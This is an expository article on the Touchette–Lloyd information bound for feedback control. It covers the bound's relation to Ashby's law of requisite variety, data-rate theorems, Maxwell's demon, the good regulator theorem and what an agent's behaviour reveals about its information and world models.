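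Patterns over time also matter in a thermodynamic result related to Ashby's law. Boyd, Mandal and Crutchfield (2016), in *Leveraging Environmental Correlations*, studied information ratchets, devices that read a sequence of symbols and use it to turn heat into work. A ratchet needs no memory to exploit an uncorrelated sequence, but it needs memory to make the best use of correlations between symbols. They summarize this as "memory leverages memory". Their bound shares vocabulary with the Touchette–Lloyd inequality but is a different result, because it concerns the work extracted and depends on the difference in entropy per symbol between the output and input sequences.

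### Who connected the two results?

Touchette and Lloyd did not present their inequality as a version of Ashby's law. Their 2004 paper never names the law and cites Ashby's book only in passing, among works that describe controllers as systems that gather and use information. Touchette's thesis, citing a 1965 paper by Ashby, tentatively places cybernetics researchers among those who treated control as an information process, but only qualitatively. That description does not fit Ashby's 1956 book, which contains a proof using Shannon's entropy. The book is not in the thesis's bibliography.

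Touchette traced the ideas in his thesis to other sources. He set out to continue the study of information and control from where Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, had left it, and took the signalman from him. He also drew on the physics of Maxwell's demon, including Leo Szilard's 1929 argument that one bit of information can lower a gas's entropy by at most one bit. He credited the conceptual basis to earlier work by Lloyd, including a 1996 paper with Jean-Jacques Slotine on information and control.

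Conant's 1969 paper is a closer link between Ashby's law and the Touchette–Lloyd bound. It ties regulation to the "transinformation", another name for mutual information, between a regulator and the system that opposes it. Conant worked in Ashby's tradition, and in 1970 he and Ashby published a theorem in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. Touchette's thesis cites a 1976 paper by Conant, but groups it with work on information that did not specifically address control.

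Girolami and colleagues made the connection explicit in 2015. They wrote Ashby's law with the H(R|D) term, identified H(R) − H(R|D) as mutual information, and stated that control theorists had independently rederived the law. For this they cite Touchette and Lloyd's 2000 and 2004 papers, among others, and they thank Lloyd for discussions. "Rederived" is accurate when the baseline is zero, but their formula has no baseline term, so it does not cover the full Touchette–Lloyd theorem.

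Girolami and colleagues were interested in quantum systems, and conjectured that quantum correlations could help a regulator. In classical systems H(R|D) is never negative, but in quantum systems it can be negative when the regulator and disturbance are entangled, meaning that they share correlations with no classical equivalent. Putting a negative value into Ashby's formula lowers the minimum entropy of the outcome. Touchette had raised a similar question in his thesis, noting that the mutual information between two quantum systems can exceed the entropy of either one. *A Quantum Law of Requisite Variety*, a later conference abstract by Girolami, reports extending the law to open quantum systems and running a test on a five-qubit IBM chip. It also describes the classical law as rediscovered in control theory.

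Ashby's law was already a formal result before the Touchette–Lloyd bound, so calling the bound a formalization of the law could mislead. In his online notes, *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972*, the statistician Cosma Shalizi calls the law "a very simple theorem of information theory". The counting version does not need probabilities, and Ashby pointed out in *Requisite variety and its implications for the control of complex systems* (1958) that the law uses concepts more primitive than entropy. Girolami and colleagues argue that the original count is more appropriate than Shannon's entropy for a process that runs only once or whose repetitions are not independent.

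Mathematically, the Touchette–Lloyd bound is better described as a generalization of Ashby's law than as a formalization of it, and the historical record fits independent rediscovery better than descent from Ashby's work. The bound does formalize Ashby's verbal claim that a regulator's capacity to regulate cannot exceed its capacity as a communication channel, because the mutual information I(D;R) cannot exceed the capacity of the channel from the disturbance to the response.

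## The bound in control theory, physics and the study of agents

The Touchette–Lloyd bound covers one step of control, but most controllers act on the same system repeatedly. After the first step, an action can carry information about the state even if the controller has no sensor. Suppose a controller tosses a coin, sets a bit to match it, and then uses its memory of the toss to return the bit to 0. The second action carries one bit of information about the state, which comes from the controller's own earlier action.

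Touchette and Lloyd therefore conditioned every term on the history of past actions, written here as C_past:

H(X_t|C_past) − H(X_t+1|C_past) ≤ ΔH_open + I(X_t;C_t|C_past)

In the coin example the information term is now zero, because the record of the toss already determines the bit. Conditioning also makes a continuous-time version of the bound possible. The total correlation between state and action does not shrink as the time step shrinks, so dividing it by the length of the step gives an infinite rate in the limit. New information can shrink with the step, so its rate can stay finite. If the limits exist, the rate at which feedback removes entropy is at most the open-loop rate plus the rate at which the controller gathers new information.

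*Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (Cao and Feito, 2012) gives the total entropy reduction due to information in a physical system over many steps as the sum of the terms I(X_k;C_k|C_1,…,C_k−1), so measuring an unchanged quantity twice counts only once. Entropy here is the uncertainty of someone who knows every action so far. The single-step theorem is stricter because it uses H(X') instead of H(X'|C).

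### Controlling a chaotic map

Touchette and Lloyd illustrated repeated control with simulations of the logistic map, x_n+1 = r x_n(1 − x_n). For the values of r they chose, the map is chaotic, so nearby trajectories separate exponentially, at an average rate called the Lyapunov exponent, λ. The target was the fixed point x* = 1 − 1/r. A trajectory that starts exactly there stays there, but any small error grows. The controller used Ott, Grebogi and Yorke's method, which adjusts r in proportion to the measured error whenever the trajectory comes close to the target. In one run, the controller held the trajectory near 0.7355 from step 50 to step 150, and the chaos returned as soon as they switched the controller off.

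The bound predicts how tightly such a controller can hold the state. Without sensing, an interval of width ε stretches on average by a factor of e^λ per step, so the open-loop baseline is −λ, measured in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). A coarse-grained sensor, which reports only which cell of width ε_m contains the state, supplies ln(ε/ε_m) nats. Once control has settled, the entropy stops changing, so

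0 ≤ −λ + ln(ε/ε_m), which gives ε ≥ e^λ ε_m

Touchette and Lloyd estimated ε from about 10,000 trajectories at each of four target points, where the exponent λ ranged from 0.17 to 0.55 nats. The predicted minimum width was 1.19 to 1.73 times the sensor's cell, and every simulated interval was slightly wider than the minimum. With a sensor that added Gaussian noise of variance N, the predicted minimum variance was (e^(2λ) − 1)N, and the results were much further above it. Touchette and Lloyd attributed this gap to the control rule, which passes the sensor's noise on to the state, like the controller that subtracts the whole of a noisy measurement.

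These figures probably understate how close the coarse-grained controller came to the optimum. The exponent λ is an average over the whole chaotic trajectory, but near the fixed point the map stretches distances by a factor of r − 2. This factor is 1.60 to 1.93 at the four targets, larger than e^λ in each case, so the true minimum for a small interval is higher than the predicted one.

### The data-rate theorem

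Control engineers have studied a similar question for linear systems, which is how many bits per step the controller must receive to keep an unstable system's state from growing without bound. A linear system multiplies its state by a fixed factor, an eigenvalue, along each of certain directions. A direction is unstable if its eigenvalue has a magnitude above 1. The smallest channel capacity that permits stabilization is the sum of the logarithms of the unstable eigenvalues' magnitudes. This is the data-rate theorem, as *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) summarizes it. Tatikonda and Mitter proved a general version for systems without noise. Nair and Evans proved a counterpart for noisy systems, where the goal is to keep the mean square of the state bounded.

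In a simple example, a quantity triples at each step and then receives a disturbance from a range of width w. The controller knows that the quantity lies in an interval of width L. The sensor divides this interval into M equal parts and reports which part contains the quantity. The controller can cancel the midpoint of that part, so the next interval has width 3L/M + w. With four messages, the width settles at 4w. With three, it grows by w at every step, and with two it grows exponentially. Stabilization therefore takes more than three messages, or more than log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits per step. *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system* proves the corresponding threshold, M > a, for a quantity multiplied by any a ≥ 1. In that paper, the disturbances are random and can be arbitrarily large, so the sensor switches to coarser divisions when the quantity leaves the expected range and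 to finer ones when it returns.

The entropy bound gives the same threshold for this example. Tripling adds log₂ 3 bits of entropy per step, so steady control requires at least that much new information. The data-rate theorem also shows that any capacity above the threshold is enough to keep the state small, given a suitable coder and controller. Low entropy does not guarantee a small state. A variable that equals 0 with probability 0.99 and a million with probability 0.01 has only 0.08 bits of entropy, but its mean square is ten billion.

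The two results can also give different numbers. Suppose each step multiplies a system's state by 2, 3 and ½ along three directions. The data-rate theorem requires log₂ 2 + log₂ 3 ≈ 2.58 bits per step. The volume of a set of states grows by a factor of 2 × 3 × ½ = 3, so the entropy bound for the whole state requires 1.58 bits. Shrinkage in the stable direction offsets some of the growth in total entropy, but it doesn't stop the state from diverging in the other two directions. The entropy bound also gives 2.58 bits when applied to the unstable directions alone.

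A noisy channel imposes a further requirement, because an uncorrected error grows along with the unstable state. *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization* shows that stabilization depends on the channel's anytime capacity, the rate at which it can carry messages while the probability that old messages still contain errors falls fast enough. Mutual information alone does not measure how quickly that probability falls.

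For nonlinear systems, the smallest data rate that can hold a state at an equilibrium depends on the eigenvalues of the linear approximation there. In the logistic map, the relevant factor is r − 2. Turbulent flows are much harder to linearize. Lozano-Durán and Arranz (2022), in *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems*, treat the sensor and actuator together as a device that reduces the unknown information about the state, and apply the idea to reducing drag in flows along a wall.

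### Maxwell's demon and the second law

The bound also limits how much heat a Maxwell's demon can turn into work. For a controller that works in cycles on a system at temperature T, each bit of entropy removed corresponds to kT ln 2 of extracted heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant, or about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. Touchette and Lloyd concluded that each bit of information lets feedback extract at most kT ln 2 more than the maximum for open-loop control. The second law of thermodynamics still holds because the demon must eventually clear its memory, and by Landauer's principle erasing a bit releases at least kT ln 2 of heat. Wojciech Zurek pointed out that the demon can compress its record first, so the minimum heat released depends on the compressed length, which is another reason to count only non-redundant information. Cao and Feito also describe how Sagawa and Ueda extended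 the fluctuation theorem and the Jarzynski relation, two results about systems far from equilibrium, to include feedback and mutual information. How much a bit can improve performance depends on how performance is measured. Cao and Feito review feedback ratchets, which switch a potential on and off to push randomly moving particles one way. In these ratchets, the possible gain in power is at most proportional to the information per step, while the limit on the gain in particle flow is proportional to the square root of that information.

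### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby asked in 1970 whether a successful regulator must contain a model of what it regulates. In their theorem, a system S and a regulator R jointly determine an outcome Z, and an optimal regulator minimizes the entropy H(Z). They proved that the simplest optimal regulator's response is a function of the system's state, R = h(S), and called such a regulator a model of the system.

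To see why, suppose that an optimal regulator sometimes uses one response to a given state and sometimes another, and that the two lead to different outcomes. Shifting probability toward the outcome that is more common overall would make the distribution of outcomes more uneven and lower its entropy, so the regulator could not have been optimal. All the responses it uses for a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome, and it can drop all but one of them without changing the outcome.

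This is a weak sense of "model". If one response is best for every state, h is constant and the regulator carries no information about the system. The theorem also applies only to optimal regulators. The Touchette–Lloyd bound applies to any controller and sets a minimum amount of information, but it does not require the action to be a function of the state.

*A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* extends the 1970 result to noisy outcomes and to regulators that see only part of the system. If such a regulator minimizes entropy without unnecessary randomness, its response depends only on the probabilities its observation implies for the system's state. The regulator behaves as if it calculated these probabilities, but the proof does not show that anything inside it does so. A commenter objected that a thermostat regulates temperature without modelling anything and falls outside the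 theorem. The author agreed that the theorem is a toy model with little use in practical control.

Control theory has a more demanding result, the internal model principle. For linear systems, a controller that cancels a class of disturbances perfectly and robustly must contain a copy of the process that generates them. For example, a controller that removes a constant offset of unknown size needs an integrator, which accumulates past errors.

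### Inferring information from behavior

Researchers who study the foundations of agency ask a related question: if something reliably brings about an outcome, must it have a model of its environment? The Touchette–Lloyd bound gives a partial answer when rearranged as

I(X;C) ≥ ΔH − ΔH_open^max

An observer who knows the baseline and sees a larger entropy reduction can conclude, without looking inside the agent, that its actions carry information about the environment.

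The guaranteed amount of information may be far below the true amount. In the guessing game described earlier, the controller that sees four of the five bits and guesses that the last is 1 removes 2.17 bits of entropy. Subtracting the baseline of 1 bit leaves a guarantee of only 1.17 bits of information, although the actions carry 4 bits.

*Proof Explained* suggests two ways to narrow the gap. One is to replace H(X') with H(X'|C), which raises the guarantee to about 3.06 bits. This requires knowing the actions, though, and an observer who knows them can usually calculate the mutual information directly. The other is to change the starting distribution. If every string ends in 1, the controller always guesses correctly and removes all 4 bits of entropy, which guarantees 3 bits of information. In the harsher version of the game, where a wrong guess scatters the string at random, the baseline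 is zero and the same test guarantees all 4 bits.

Sometimes the bound guarantees nothing. Suppose it rains with probability ½, and a person succeeds by going out with an umbrella if it is raining or without one if it is dry. Staying at home always counts as failure. Someone who succeeds 99% of the time in either weather must know a good deal about the weather. But the outcome, success or failure, still has 0.08 bits of entropy, so the entropy reduction is 0.92 bits. Staying at home makes failure certain and removes the full bit, so the baseline is 1 bit and the guaranteed information is less than zero. Even for a person who never fails, the guaranteed information is zero, because the baseline includes every way of making the outcome predictable, even those that defeat the purpose.

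### Measuring distance from a goal

A theorem from 2026 avoids this problem by replacing entropy with divergence from a goal. The divergence of a distribution q from a distribution p is

D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log₂ [p(x)/q(x)]

For each initial state, the loss is the divergence of the actual outcome distribution from the goal distribution, which is zero only when the two are identical. A policy's overall loss is the average over initial states. The new baseline is the smallest loss that any open-loop policy can achieve.

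If a policy meets the goal exactly, its actions must carry at least as many bits of information about the state as this baseline. The proof compares the policy with an open-loop version that chooses the same actions equally often but ignores the state. The average divergence between their action distributions is I(X;C). The system's dynamics cannot increase a divergence, so the two policies' outcome distributions diverge by at most I(X;C). Since the original policy's outcomes match the goal, I(X;C) is at least the open-loop version's loss, which is at least the baseline.

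In the umbrella example, the goal is certain success. The best open-loop policy takes the umbrella half the time and has a loss of 1 bit, so reaching the goal requires 1 bit of information. The choice of measure matters, because always taking the umbrella also succeeds half the time but has infinite loss, since it never succeeds in dry weather. For policies that miss the goal, the general theorem needs a correction term. A direct calculation for this example shows that succeeding 99% of the time in either weather takes at least 0.92 bits.

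Unlike the entropy baseline, the new one uses the actual starting distribution. Using that distribution failed for entropy in the four-state system discussed earlier, but it works for divergence. Choosing between that system's two actions at random leads to state 0 half the time, while feedback leads there every time. The divergence between these results is 1 bit, equal to the information the sensor supplies. The goal can also be a distribution with high entropy, such as a poker player's mixture of raising, calling and folding, chosen so that opponents cannot exploit it.

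Ruffini (2025), in *The Algorithmic Regulator*, drops the assumption of a known probability distribution over states and considers a single run. He measures the complexity of an output by K, the length of the shortest program that produces it. If the output has complexity a with the regulator on and b with it off, the regulator's success is Δ = b − a. The information shared by a world W and a regulator R is M = K(W) + K(R) − K(W,R), the length saved by describing them together. Assigning higher prior probability to shorter programs, Ruffini proves that

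P(W,R | output) ≤ C · 2^(M − Δ)

where C is a constant. Each bit by which the shared information falls short of Δ halves this limit. Ruffini concludes that a successful regulator very probably shares a lot of information with its world.

This conclusion does not follow from the inequality, which limits the probability of each pair of world and regulator separately. Suppose that each possible world prints a different random string of b bits unless someone presses an off switch, and that the regulator presses it. The regulator shares almost no information with any of these worlds. Each pair is improbable, but there are 2^b of them, and their combined probability can be substantial. Touchette and Lloyd's baseline includes open-loop control, so it would already include the effect of the off switch, whereas Ruffini compares the regulator only with having none. His measure is also limited in practice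 because no algorithm can calculate K exactly for every output.

### Information about a state and models of the world

A controller can have information about the current state without having a model of how the world works. In the eight-state system, the controller that adds X instead of subtracting it has all 3 bits of information about the state but uses them wrongly. Even a controller that acts correctly may be following a fixed list of responses, unable to predict what a different action would do. *Proof Explained* leaves open whether a similar theorem could detect knowledge of the dynamics.

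Richens, Everitt and Abel prove in *General agents need world models* that any agent able to generalize to goals with many steps must have learned a predictive model of its environment's dynamics, and that an observer can extract this model from the agent's policy. Better performance or more complex goals require a more accurate model. The proof requires the agent to succeed at many goals, whereas the Touchette–Lloyd bound can apply to an agent that does only one thing.

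Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Information-theoretic analysis of world models in optimal reward maximizers*, calculate how much an optimal policy reveals about the dynamics of its environment. They assume an environment with n states and m actions, in which all possible dynamics are equally likely beforehand. A deterministic policy that is optimal for any non-constant reward conveys exactly n log₂ m bits about the dynamics. This equals the entropy of a policy chosen at random, since there are m^n ways to assign one action to each state. With 10 states and 4 actions, the policy conveys 20 bits, whereas listing the most likely next state for each of the 40 combinations of state and action would take about 133 bits.
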